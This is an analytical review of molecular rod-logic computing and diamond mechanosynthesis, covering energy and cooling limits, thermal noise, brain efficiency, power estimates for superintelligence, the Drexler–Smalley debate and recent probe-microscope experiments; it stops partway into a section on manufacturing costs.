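Merkle (1989), in *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10^-24 joules*, compared rod logic with a superconducting device that Konstantin Likharev had proposed. Rod logic was then estimated to use about 10^-21 joules and take 50 picoseconds per operation at room temperature. Likharev's device was expected to use 10^-24 joules, but it took a nanosecond and had to be kept at 4 kelvin. Merkle remarked that most of the difference would disappear if the rods ran slower and colder, and simple arithmetic supports this. Slowing the rods twentyfold reduces their energy use to 5 × 10^-23 joules per operation, and cooling them to 4 kelvin would reduce it to below 10^-24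 if friction falls in proportion to temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature. With that work included, Likharev's device uses about 7.5 × 10^-23 joules per operation, somewhat more than the slowed rods use without cooling.

Slow operation is less of a handicap if hardware is cheap. A hundred copies of a reversible computer, each running at a tenth of full speed, use the same power as one at full speed and do ten times the work. In general, the amount of reversible computing possible at a fixed power grows with the square root of the number of devices. A lot of cheap hardware can therefore make reversible computing more energy-efficient, which makes the cost of hardware more important.

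Real devices leak some energy however slowly they run, so beyond a certain point, slowing them down increases the energy lost per operation. According to Frank, reducing the leakage eventually requires modestly larger devices. Frank and Shukla treat the least possible heat at a given speed as an open research question.

The clock also has to recover the moving parts' kinetic energy on every swing. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022), in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, doubt that tiny springs could recover enough of it. In ultra-high vacuum, the tips of atomic force microscopes vibrating at 10 to 100 megahertz lose between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of their energy per radian of oscillation, and logic gates would probably lose more. Even at a ten-thousandth, the design with links and joints would lose about 10^-23 joules per lock per cycle. That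 is nearly 300 times the heat claimed for a complete NAND operation, and about the same as the heat for a rod-logic gate. The headline figure of 10^21 floating-point operations per joule may therefore be too high by a factor of several hundred.

Frank argues that reversible computing is worth pursuing because any new kind of irreversible switch would still use energy to erase information, and so could beat the best silicon transistors only by a modest factor. In 2003 he projected that by the middle of this century reversible nanocomputers would be thousands of times more cost-effective than conventional machines of the same date for most demanding general-purpose work.

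This projection comes from a mathematical model of future devices and assumes that the engineering problems get solved. It doesn't depend on mechanosynthesis, because the model is meant to cover any technology. By 2018 little had happened. Frank's explanation was that ordinary chips had improved so quickly that a new technology would have had to beat several future generations of them. He added that science agencies considered the work too practical, while companies considered it too radical. He thought conventional scaling had perhaps ten years left, after which a new technology would no longer have to compete with steadily improving chips.

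### Getting the heat out

Cooling the 100-kilowatt sugar-cube computer with water that warms by 20 degrees would take 1.2 litres of water per second, or 1,200 times the cube's volume. Melting ice absorbs about four times as much heat per kilogram, so a coolant carrying fine ice particles would need to supply about 300 grams of ice per second.

Drexler proposed "fractal plumbing" in *Nanosystems*, with wide pipes that branch repeatedly into narrower ones, like blood vessels. The wide pipes carry a lot of coolant with little resistance, and the narrow branches bring it close to every processor, so heat travels only a short distance through solid material. The lecture table *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies* lists its capacity as 10 kilowatts per square centimetre of surface at 273 kelvin, the melting point of ice, compared with 100 watts for passive cooling. A computer the size of a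 sugar cube could get rid of 60 kilowatts through its six faces, a little less than it needs to.

The problem gets worse with size because heat grows with volume, which increases faster than surface area. A cubic metre packed with benchmark processors would use 9.4 × 10^11 watts, not far below the generating capacity of the United States. At 10 kilowatts per square centimetre, its surface could shed only 600 megawatts, so only one processor in 1,600 could run. Drexler recognized a similar problem with molecular motors that have a power density above 10^15 watts per cubic metre. Foresight Institute's *More energy* quotes his comment that the need for cooling would presumably prevent a whole cubic metre of them from running continuously.

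The figure of 10^28 instructions per second per cubic metre is misleading because it is correct for a speck of material but can't be scaled up to a room. A kilowatt would run about 17 billion of these processors, which would fit in a cubic millimetre, so power and cooling would limit computing long before space did. The useful figure is therefore instructions per joule.

The spare space does allow the processors to run more slowly. Filling the whole sugar cube with processors at 100 megahertz, instead of a tenth of it at 1 gigahertz, gives about the same total speed but leaves no room for extra memory. This would cut the heat from friction tenfold. If the registers still erased all their bits, though, the total power would only halve, to about 50 kilowatts, because erasing a bit takes just as much energy at the lower speed. Using reversible logic to avoid erasure as well would bring the power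 down to about 5 kilowatts, far lower than either change would achieve alone.

### Thermal noise

Everything vibrates at room temperature, and rod logic stops working if a rod strays by about 0.7 nanometres. People have long worried that molecular machines would jitter too much. In the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology debate round 1 to Merkle over Moskovits*, Merkle replied that *Nanosystems* and later work had already analysed both thermal noise and quantum uncertainty. This is a fair answer to someone who has ignored those analyses, but it doesn't settle whether they are right.

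In an online debate about rod logic, a critic used Drexler's own friction figure to estimate that random thermal motion would typically move a rod by about 0.7 nanometres during a cycle, enough to cause errors. The surrounding atoms that slow a moving rod also push it at random, so the strength of these pushes can be calculated from the friction. A stronger drive mechanism would not obviously hold the rod steadier, because the drive vibrates too.

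A defender of the design answered that solid stops, not the drive, determine where the rod comes to rest. Knobs on the rod press against these stops, which are much stiffer than the drive spring. This is a good answer, because how far a part strays from its resting place depends on temperature and stiffness, while friction affects only how quickly it jiggles. The typical displacement is the square root of the ratio of kT to stiffness. A diamond rod one nanometre square and 100 nanometres long has a stiffness of about 10 newtons per metre, which gives a displacement of 0.02 nanometres, a thirty-fifth of the error threshold. Vibration in the drive and housing adds to this displacement only to the extent that those parts are soft.

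The critic accepted that the displacement estimate was wrong if the stops work as described, but then made the stronger claim that Drexler's friction figure is too low. The critic said that this figure is about the best that flawless solid diamond could achieve at that frequency, and that rods that slide and collide should lose perhaps a thousand times as much energy. The critic later argued that the friction must be at least 100 to 1,000 times Drexler's figure. The critic thought that making the parts larger and slower would eventually work, but that the result would probably not compete with transistors.

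Nobody in the exchange settled the friction question, which would take an experiment. If the gates lose 100 to 1,000 times more energy than Drexler calculated and nothing else changes, the processor's efficiency falls to between 7 × 10^14 and 8 × 10^13 instructions per joule. Running the rods more slowly would recover much of the lost efficiency, but each processor would execute fewer instructions per second.

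Seet and colleagues offer some evidence that molecular gates can work despite thermal noise. They simulated a molecular NAND gate made of rigid groups of beads, subject to random thermal forces, and ran it at up to 2.87 gigahertz. The gates and a small circuit that adds two bits came close to wasting no energy. But connecting one gate directly to the next produced too many errors, so the circuit needed signal boosters and several external controls. The beads don't represent real molecules, and chemists can't yet make such gates efficiently.

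### How close is the brain to the limit?

The human brain uses about 20 watts. Many estimates of its computing power fall between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, which would mean 5 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule. If an operation in the brain is equivalent to one instruction, rod logic would be 2 to 2,000 times as efficient.

Per watt, the sugar cube's advantage over a brain is much smaller than its speed suggests. The cube performs 10,000 to 10 million times as many operations per second, but it also uses 5,000 times as much power. At the higher estimate of the brain's computing, nearly all of the cube's speed advantage comes from using more power.

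The brain's full 20 watts is the better figure to compare with a computer's power use, though one could argue that most of it goes on keeping the brain alive. A resting brain is still processing information, and a fair comparison that left out its resting power would have to leave out the computer's idle power too. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, who found that demanding mental tasks use only 5 per cent more energy than rest. Counting just that extra watt would make the brain look twenty times more efficient, and rod logic might then be ten times worse than the brain.

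Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argues that the brain is already close to the practical limits for a physical learning machine. He was replying in part to Yudkowsky, who had put the brain about a million times short of the thermodynamic limit. On Cannell's count of 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic operations per second, each operation uses between 7 million and 70 million times the Landauer limit. His explanation for this apparent waste has three parts:

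- A bit that must be both fast and reliable costs about one electronvolt, roughly 55 times the Landauer limit. With a weaker barrier between 0 and 1, thermal noise would flip it too often.
- A synapse does more than flip a switch. It carries out something like an analogue multiplication and addition, which takes far more energy.
- Most of the energy goes on moving signals from place to place, and the minimum cost per bit over a given distance is about the same for a nerve fibre as for a copper wire.

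*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the energy part of this analysis. Critics point out that the electronvolt is the energy needed to hold a bit steady, and that a machine can recover most of it instead of turning it into heat. They also doubt that the brain's tasks need so much energy. At the Landauer limit, 20 watts would be enough to erase about four megabytes per synapse every second, and it is hard to see why a synapse would need to erase that much.

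The argument over wiring is less one-sided. One critic claimed that copper could make the brain's wiring a hundred times more efficient, because copper conducts a hundred million times better than salt water. Cannell answered that the comparison fails because nerves send electrochemical pulses rather than simply conducting a current through salt water. Another critic argued that physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, and that smaller computers have shorter wires. Cannell agreed that light can carry bits with little loss, but said optical parts are bulky. He added that a brain ten times smaller in each direction would need a tenth of the wiring energy but have only a hundredth of the surface area to shed heat.

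Cannell may well be roughly right about computers that erase their intermediate results and lose energy along every wire, but molecular computers are meant to avoid both. A rod carries its signal by moving, and the clock recovers most of the energy. By Cannell's count of synaptic operations, the rod-logic benchmark would be 200 to 2,000 times more efficient than the brain, whereas he puts the brain within about a factor of ten of the limit. Whether his limit applies to molecular computers therefore depends on whether rods can slide with as little friction as the benchmark assumes.

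The dispute matters for what might happen after a machine reaches human level. *Brain Efficiency* argues that if the brain is near the limit, matching it will use up most of the possible hardware improvements, making a sudden jump to superintelligence less likely. A reader replied that a machine might reach human level with algorithms as capable as the brain's but without hardware as efficient.

### Would a superintelligence need too much power?

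Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence on present-day chips would need far more electricity than any country can supply. They start with the brain's power, which they put at 12 watts, and multiply it by 2.7 × 10^13, their ratio of the brain's efficiency to a computer's. They then multiply by 8 billion, the number of people the machine has to outperform, and by 3 for being smarter, a factor that comes from comparing the sizes of human and chimpanzee brains. The result is 7.8 × 10^24 watts. By the same calculation, a machine that has to surpass only one person would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

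The estimate depends almost entirely on the efficiency ratio, which comes from the Blue Brain Project's detailed simulation of mouse brain tissue. Simulating 10 million neurons took 1.46 × 10^15 floating-point operations per second and 270 kilowatts, and each second of brain activity took more than eight hours to simulate. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation would need 2.7 gigawatts and would still run about 30,000 times slower than a real brain.

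Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, but the paper uses 9 × 10^8, so its final figures are four times too high. This error matters little compared with the assumptions. The simulation's hardware performed only 5.4 × 10^9 operations per joule, while Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when the paper was written, performed 8 × 10^10 by the paper's own figures. More importantly, the calculation implies that one human brain requires 4.2 × 10^23 operations per second, which is millions of times even the high estimate of 10^17.

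The table corrects the slip and shows the power needed with different hardware. All the figures include the factor of 3.

| Hardware | One brain, Blue Brain detail | 8 billion brains, Blue Brain detail | One brain at 10^17 per second | 8 billion brains at 10^17 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain's computer | 2.3 × 10^14 W | 1.9 × 10^24 W | 56 MW | 4.4 × 10^17 W |
| Frontier | 1.6 × 10^13 W | 1.3 × 10^23 W | 3.7 MW | 3 × 10^16 W |
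| Rod logic, 10^16 per joule | 130 MW | 10^18 W | 30 W | 240 GW |

With rod logic, a modest power station could power a simulation that surpasses one person, even in Blue Brain's detail. Surpassing all of humanity would still be out of reach at that level of detail, but at 10^17 operations per second per brain, it would take about a fifth of US generating capacity. On the same estimate, a machine as efficient as Frontier would need only 3.7 megawatts to surpass one person, so the energy objection to a single superintelligence fails even without nanotechnology.

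Stiefel and Coggan would reject the lower estimate. They hold that matching the brain takes as much computation as the brain performs, that simplified neurons are not enough, and that Blue Brain's simulation leaves out so much biology that their figure is a minimum. But simulating a device can take far more computation than the device itself performs. Simulating every electron in a pocket calculator as it adds two numbers would overwhelm a supercomputer. The 8 billion is also doubtful, since it assumes that outperforming humanity requires duplicating every human brain.

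They dismiss reversible computing in one sentence, as unlikely to work at the required speeds. That overlooks using many slow processors at once, which would work for a task as parallel as a brain's. Their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, said that energy use would prevent superintelligence on current semiconductor technology. The published version calls it a "significant if not insurmountable barrier" and says that new technologies might overcome it. Molecular computers would be one such technology, so the paper's conclusion doesn't count against them.

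The discussion *USD250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* uses a very different energy budget of 20 kilowatts for each human-level AI. At that rate, the world's entire power output of just under 5 terawatts could run about 250 million of them. Rod logic, at 10^17 operations per second for each mind, would run 500 billion minds on the same power. If its friction were a thousand times higher than Drexler calculated, the number would fall to about 4 billion.

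## Can such machines be built?

Drexler's benchmark processor is a cube 400 nanometres wide. Diamond has 176 atoms per cubic nanometre, so the processor would contain between 3 and 11 billion atoms, depending on how much of the cube is empty. The sugar-cube computer needs 1.7 trillion of these processors. The processors' parts must be made of a material about as stiff as diamond, because a softer rod could bend or vibrate past the knob meant to stop it.

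Building them also has to be fast. Rintamaki reproduces a list of capabilities from *Nanosystems* in which each device performs more than a million chemical operations per second and a whole system assembles a kilogram of products in under three hours. At one atom per operation, that would take about 5 × 10^15 devices working at once.

The tools that place atoms must rarely make mistakes. A single rod-logic interlock has a volume of 16 cubic nanometres, or about 2,800 atoms. A tool that places carbon atoms two at a time would need 1,400 placements to build one, and would have an even chance of getting them all right if it failed about once in 2,000 placements. Building a whole processor in one go would require a failure rate of one in several billion. But a factory could make small parts separately, test them and throw away the bad ones, so about one in 2,000 is the fairer target.

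Finally, somebody has to build the first such device with tools that already exist.

### The case for feasibility

Drexler's precedent was the ribosome, which already builds molecules by following a program. In bacteria it adds about 20 amino acids per second and gets one in every few thousand wrong. Enzymes copy DNA with only about one error per billion letters after proofreading and repair. According to Physics World, Drexler argued that engineers ought to do much better, since they are not limited to soft materials or to what evolution happened to produce.

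These numbers support him on error rates, because cells already use checking and repair to reduce errors to the level a nanocomputer needs. They don't prove that a machine can perform a million operations per second or build in diamond, which no organism makes.

Drexler relied on calculation for the parts of the proposal without a precedent in biology. He chose designs simple enough to analyse on paper and assumed pessimistic values where he was unsure. For example, the list in *Nanosystems* gives an upper limit of 10^-21 joules for the energy a logic gate would dissipate, nearly 80 times the calculated figure for rod logic. Not every headline number has such a margin. If the gates dissipated the full 10^-21 joules, the processor could perform at most 10^15 instructions per joule, a tenth of the figure in the same list. A margin also protects only against misjudging the size of a known effect,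 not against an effect that nobody thought of, such as an unplanned reaction between a tool and the workpiece.

Freitas, Merkle and their collaborators simulated the chemistry in detail. Their most-studied tool is a small diamond-like cage with two germanium atoms that hold a pair of carbon atoms. Releasing the pair after it bonds to a diamond surface is the difficult part, because pulling it back off takes slightly less energy than leaving it there. In simulations by Mann and colleagues, the germanium tool left the pair behind only once in five attempts, and a silicon version never did. Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface* describes a later simulation, published in 2006, which took more than 100,000 hours of processor time. In this simulation, the germanium tool succeeded at both 80 kelvin and room temperature. Because the results for the same tool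 differ so much, neither simulation is a good substitute for an experiment.

Freitas and Merkle later proposed nine tools that they thought would be enough to build diamond. According to *A six degree of freedom nanomanipulator design based on carbon nanotube bundles* (2010), seven of the nine are variants of adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms arranged as in diamond, with a different atom or group at one corner. The proposal was theoretical, and as of 2024 Rintamaki knew of no published experiment that had followed it up directly.

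### Smalley's fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he wrote that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers", as quoted by the Foresight Institute. A chemical reaction involves about ten atoms in a tiny space. Smalley assumed that an assembler would need a finger to control each one, and argued that the fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

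Drexler replied that no assembler he had proposed had the fingers Smalley described. He explained in letters to Smalley that the machine would position whole reactive molecules. The atoms within a molecule already hold one another in place, so they need no separate control. The letters appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003).

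This answers the "fat fingers" objection. The "sticky fingers" problem is real in a milder form, because the germanium tool could fail to release its load. But a designer can choose which atoms hold the load so that it bonds more weakly to the tool than to the workpiece.

Smalley then changed his argument. If the assembler used something like an enzyme in place of fingers, he wrote, it would have to work in water, and so couldn't make silicon, steel or anything else that needs dry conditions. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and keeping them apart until then would prevent most unwanted reactions. In a letter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), he added that he had yet to find a scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled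 synthesis needs water.

Smalley was wrong that precise chemistry needs water. Chemists carry out precise reactions in many other liquids, and manufacturers grow diamond and silicon crystals from gases. His better argument, in his closing letter, is that a robot arm can't control enough of a reaction. Two molecules can approach each other in many ways, and each of their atoms can move as they react. The arm controls only a few of these motions, so it will usually cause a reaction other than the intended one. Smalley expected the reactions that work reliably under mechanical control to form a "very, very short list".

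Drexler answered that if a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer should change the conditions or make something else. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many reactions would work. A few might be enough for computing, since a rod-logic computer can consist almost entirely of carbon and hydrogen, and Freitas and Merkle's set has only nine tools. The argument therefore depends on whether those few reactions work and how often they fail.

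### Jones and the physics of small things

Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, had different objections. As Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* explains, he accepts that nature's molecular machines prove that a very capable nanotechnology is possible. But he thinks those machines work because they suit the physics of their surroundings, which is very different from the physics of cogs and steel. Physics World lists three of the differences:

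- Water is effectively very thick at this scale. A bacterium that stops swimming coasts for less than the width of an atom.
- Everything jiggles, because the surrounding molecules constantly bombard it. This is called Brownian motion.
- Surfaces attract one another strongly, so small parts tend to stick together.

Cells use these effects. In a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2014), Jones gave the examples of self-assembling parts and motors driven by Brownian motion. He was more optimistic about "soft" routes, such as building with DNA, than about "hard" ones that copy mechanical engineering.

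In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) replied to a magazine article by Jones, arguing that the points he raised were known research challenges and not "showstoppers". Much of this exchange was about medical robots in the bloodstream and matters little for computers, whose moving parts would sit in a sealed vacuum, where water can't slow them down and proteins can't stick to them.

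Surface forces remain a problem even in a vacuum. Freitas and Merkle's answer is superlubricity, which experimenters have demonstrated. If the atoms of two hard surfaces are spaced so that they don't line up, the bumps on one can't all settle into the hollows of the other. The sideways forces largely cancel, and the surfaces slide easily. This should help a rod slide in its channel, but not when the rod's knobs strike their stops a billion times per second. Freitas and Merkle also argue that tiny diamond parts wouldn't turn into graphite as long as something such as hydrogen caps the loose bonds on their surfaces.

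On Brownian motion, a reply to Jones in *The hard limits of hard nanotech* points out that scanning microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This is good evidence that thermal vibration doesn't rule out precise positioning. But a microscope holds its tip with solid parts centimetres across, while a nanofactory would have to use an arm perhaps a hundred nanometres long, which would bend much more easily.

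In Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones complained that many opponents considered the flaws too obvious to argue about, while supporters often answered any criticism by saying that everything had already been worked out in *Nanosystems*. Freitas and Merkle, on the supporters' side, objected to Jones's reference to 15 years of intense research, replying that diamond-like nanomachinery had so far received none.

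Drexler had been asking for an independent scientific review, and the US National Research Council published one in 2006 as part of *A Matter of Size*, its review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The committee accepted that one could calculate in theory what molecular manufacturing systems might do, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions they would achieve, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. The review neither endorsed nor refuted Drexler, but the argument for cheap computing depends on the properties that the committee said could not yet be reliably predicted.

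### Moving atoms with a probe

Nearly all the relevant experiments use scanning probe microscopes. In a scanning tunnelling microscope, a sharp tip hovers within about a nanometre of a surface, and a small current crosses the gap. The current changes steeply with distance, so the instrument can map single atoms. An atomic force microscope measures the force on the tip instead. Both instruments can also push atoms around.

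In 1990 Don Eigler's group at IBM wrote the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel, at 4 kelvin. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so this showed precise positioning but very little chemistry. In 2016 another group stored a kilobyte in the arrangement of atoms on a surface. A Japanese experiment in 2003 was closer to what Drexler envisioned. It used an atomic force microscope at 78 kelvin to pick silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put them back by mechanical contact. Rintamaki considers it one of the most important results in the field, because the microscope's tip both broke strong chemical bonds and formed them.

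Doing the same with diamond proved much harder. In 2004 Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, began corresponding with Chris Phoenix, an advocate of molecular manufacturing. Moriarty, whose research group moved single molecules, doubted that even the simplest step in the published proposals was feasible. For example, preparing the germanium tool meant using another tool to pull hydrogen off it, and he asked how the experimenter would find one with the other. He had also seen many experiments ruined when a molecule stuck permanently to the tip.

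Freitas responded by writing to Moriarty, who agreed to try the experiments. The British research council that funds physics gave Moriarty a grant, and work began in 2008. After ten months, his team had only a few blurred images of a diamond surface. Diamond surfaces take much more preparation than silicon, which can be cleaned by heating it to about 1,200 °C with an electric current, leaving large flat terraces. A blunted tip can be repaired by pressing it into silicon, but diamond is too hard for this, so the researchers had to move a damaged tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. The team switched to silicon and mechanically flipped pairs of surface atoms back and forth, but didn't build anything in diamond.

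Hydrogen lithography has come much closer to useful devices. A layer of hydrogen on a silicon crystal blocks reactions, and electrons from a microscope tip can knock off chosen hydrogen atoms to expose the silicon beneath. The experimenter then lets in a gas whose molecules react only at the exposed spots. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, list single-atom transistors and quantum logic gates among the results. They also explain that the gas molecules arrive at random angles, so the final position is not always exact, and that researchers have achieved atomic precision with only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

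The bare silicon sites can also serve as circuit elements. In 2018 a group at the University of Alberta used them to build, atom by atom, a working OR gate less than 30 square nanometres in area. The gate is electronic and lies flat on the crystal. It could not work in a computer by itself, because it needs the microscope to set its inputs and read its output.

### Turning the microscope upside down

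The atoms at the end of an ordinary metal tip are jumbled in an unknown arrangement, so a chemical reaction that works with one tip may fail with the next. Barrera and colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies solved this problem by swapping the roles of tip and sample.

In their "inverted" microscope, the probe ends in a flat silicon terrace tens of nanometres across, and the sharp objects are molecules scattered over the sample below. Each molecule has an adamantane cage containing a germanium atom, three legs that bond to the sample, and two carbon atoms sticking up from the top, capped by an iodine atom. When the probe passes over a molecule, the current between them produces an image of the probe, so the experimenters can see where they are building. They also know the structure of the molecules, which serve as the tools, because chemists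 made them in bulk.

Removing one hydrogen atom from the probe works as follows:

1. Choose a molecule and use it to image the building site.
2. Raise the voltage to knock off the iodine, which leaves a highly reactive carbon atom at the top.
3. Line this atom up with the chosen hydrogen atom and set the voltage to zero.
4. Bring the two together by a set distance and pull them apart.
5. Take another image. If nothing has changed, try again, 50 picometres closer.

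According to the group's calculations, an energy barrier of 1.2 electronvolts keeps the hydrogen in place when the molecule is further away. At close range, the barrier disappears and the hydrogen crosses over by itself, even near absolute zero. Movement drives the reaction without heat or current, so the reaction fits Drexler's definition of mechanosynthesis. It also answers Moriarty's question about finding the tool.

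In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same molecules to add atoms. They exposed two neighbouring silicon sites and pressed the reactive carbon pair against them, so that the pair bonded to the silicon and broke away from the germanium. With fresh molecules, they placed more pairs alongside the first, or attached a second pair to it to make a chain of four carbon atoms. Their largest pattern is an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. The pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

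The third set of results is for silicon without the hydrogen. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that the same tool left its carbon pair behind only about half the time and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They then made a tool with shorter legs and replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly. This tool removed a silicon atom every time, at both 4 and 77 kelvin, and they used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size.

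| Operation | Successes | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | Cowie and colleagues |
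| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* describes the CBN papers as the beginning of an experimental answer to the question Drexler and Smalley disagreed about. The results so far partly support each of them. Pressing the tool against bare silicon gave the unwanted reaction nearly half the time, which is the kind of problem Smalley predicted. The experimenters then gained control by preparing the site or redesigning the tool, as Drexler had said they should. Very few reactions are reliable yet, but they now include removing atoms, adding carbon to silicon and adding carbon to carbon.

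### How solid are the results?

Because nobody can directly check a carbon pair's bonds, the CBN researchers identify their products by comparing microscope images with simulated ones and by noting how the tool's image of the surface changes after a reaction. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026) provides one useful cross-check. The company's researchers made carbon pairs by a different method, stripping the hydrogen from small gas molecules on bare silicon. These pairs land at random places but form the same structures.

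All this evidence comes from one company with a commercial interest in the outcome. The papers are preprints, and the carbon-placing experiments had not been peer reviewed when Future Timeline covered them. Blue and colleagues state that the underlying data are the company's intellectual property and not public. The reports of the experiments give detailed methods and count failures as well as successes, which makes them far more informative than a press release, but another laboratory still needs to repeat the experiments.

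Damian Allis, a chemist at the Canadian Bank Note Company (CBN), writes in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, on his blog Somewhereville, that he joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008 alongside two of the field's best-known advocates, and that CBN bought the firm in 2017. In *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (Somewhereville, 2025), he writes that the group filed patent applications instead of publishing journal articles until its first experimental preprint, in August 2025. A patent can describe a method that nobody has yet made to work, so the case for feasibility should rest on the preprints rather than on the much longer list of patents.

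### From eighteen atoms to a gate

The best success rate for placing carbon is 97 per cent. At that rate, the chance of making all 1,400 placements in a rod-logic interlock without a mistake is about 3 in 10^19. Removing silicon has succeeded in all 163 attempts, but that record is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. The target failure rate for one interlock is 0.05 per cent.

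Correcting mistakes would relax this target. The microscope takes an image after every attempt, so the operator sees a mistake at once. When a removal left a stray silicon atom on the surface, Blue and colleagues picked it up with another tool. Some mistakes are harder to undo. When Cowie and colleagues tried to form the second four-carbon chain, they repeatedly got the same wrong structure, and they don't yet know which of two reactions produces it.

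Speed is further off than accuracy. Neither of the 2026 papers gives a building rate, but each placement requires a fresh molecule and several images, and an image usually takes minutes. If a placement takes ten minutes, an interlock would take ten days of continuous work, and the benchmark processor would take tens of thousands of years. The *Nanosystems* figure of a million operations per second is 600 million times faster than one placement every ten minutes.

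The slowness comes mostly from the size of the microscope. According to a note in Rintamaki's review, the large piezoelectric crystals that move the tip limit its speed, and a nanoscale arm would not need them. But that arm has to be built first, and the one in *Nanosystems* has 4 million atoms, which would take a single microscope 38 years to place at two atoms every ten minutes. Running many probes in parallel or building a simpler first arm would help.

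The products made so far also differ in kind from machine parts. They are flat patterns and short chains of carbon on silicon. They contain no diamond, and none of them moves. Rintamaki divides the path to macroscopic products into five steps: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. The CBN group has completed the first step and begun the second.

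Advocates expected to be further along by now. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle started in the early 2000s, planned to have many tools building complex structures in parallel by 2023 and nanofactories on sale by 2030. It never got the funding it wanted. *Nanofactory Roadmap* (Freitas and Merkle, 2006) lists detailed plans that they wrote between 2008 and 2010 but released only in 2025. The collaboration also keeps a list of unsolved technical challenges, which is most extensive for the basic chemistry of building diamond. This may only be because researchers have studied that chemistry most closely, in which case the lists for later stages will grow when researchers study them too.

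### Starting in water

In 2003 Drexler told Smalley that he still expected the first machines to assemble themselves in liquid and then help build better ones, with microscope probes as a possible aid.

DNA is the most developed material for this. In a technique called DNA origami, hundreds of short strands fold one long strand into a chosen shape, typically about 100 nanometres across. Every short strand has its own sequence and binds in only one place, so it can carry another molecule to a known position. A single test tube can produce hundreds of billions of copies at once, which would provide the large numbers that a microscope cannot. MNT Weekly Delta (2026), an anonymous digest, reports new design rules from the University of Texas at Austin for folding origami faster and with fewer failures, and a computational method for designing structures of a thousand nanometres or more.

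DNA, however, is soft, and its attachment points are usually about six nanometres apart, roughly forty times the length of a carbon bond. Designed proteins are stiffer and more precise, but still far less stiff than diamond. So researchers can now make either precise structures of a few atoms or vast numbers of imprecise structures. Drexler's route requires a soft machine that can build a stiffer one, and nobody has built such a machine yet.

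## Would the computing be cheap?

The usual argument that the computing would be cheap compares self-copying manufacturing devices to potatoes. A potato contains tens of thousands of genes and proteins, yet it costs less than a dollar a pound. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997) attributes this to the potato's ability to make more potatoes from soil, water, air and sunlight. A manufacturing device that could copy itself should likewise be cheap, and so should anything else it made.

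Suppose the feedstock, energy and labour for a kilogram of product cost m dollars, and a kilogram of factory makes N kilograms of product before it wears out. The cost of each kilogram of product then also includes the cost of 1/N of a kilogram of factory. The machines in an ordinary factory come from other industries and can be very expensive. But nanofactories would make nanofactories, so a kilogram of factory would cost the same as a kilogram of anything else they make. If that cost is c, then c = m + c/N, which gives c = m/(1 − 1/N).

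*Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (Freitas, 2006) describes a hypothetical 10-kilogram household machine that makes a kilogram of goods per hour and runs half the time for ten years. It makes about 44,000 kilograms, so N is about 4,400 and wear adds only about 0.02 per cent to the cost. Even a factory that made just twice its own weight before breaking down would only double the cost. The price of a product therefore depends almost entirely on m and on the cost of designing the product and the first factory, which the formula leaves out.

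### The estimate in *Nanosystems*

Drexler estimated production costs in the manufacturing systems chapter of *Nanosystems*. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, his example factory turns a solution of small organic molecules into an object of about a kilogram in about an hour. They report his conclusion that materials would make up most of the basic cost of production, and they put the price of materials at 10 to 50 cents per kilogram, using propane as an example. The estimate excludes development, distribution and any costs that the law imposes.

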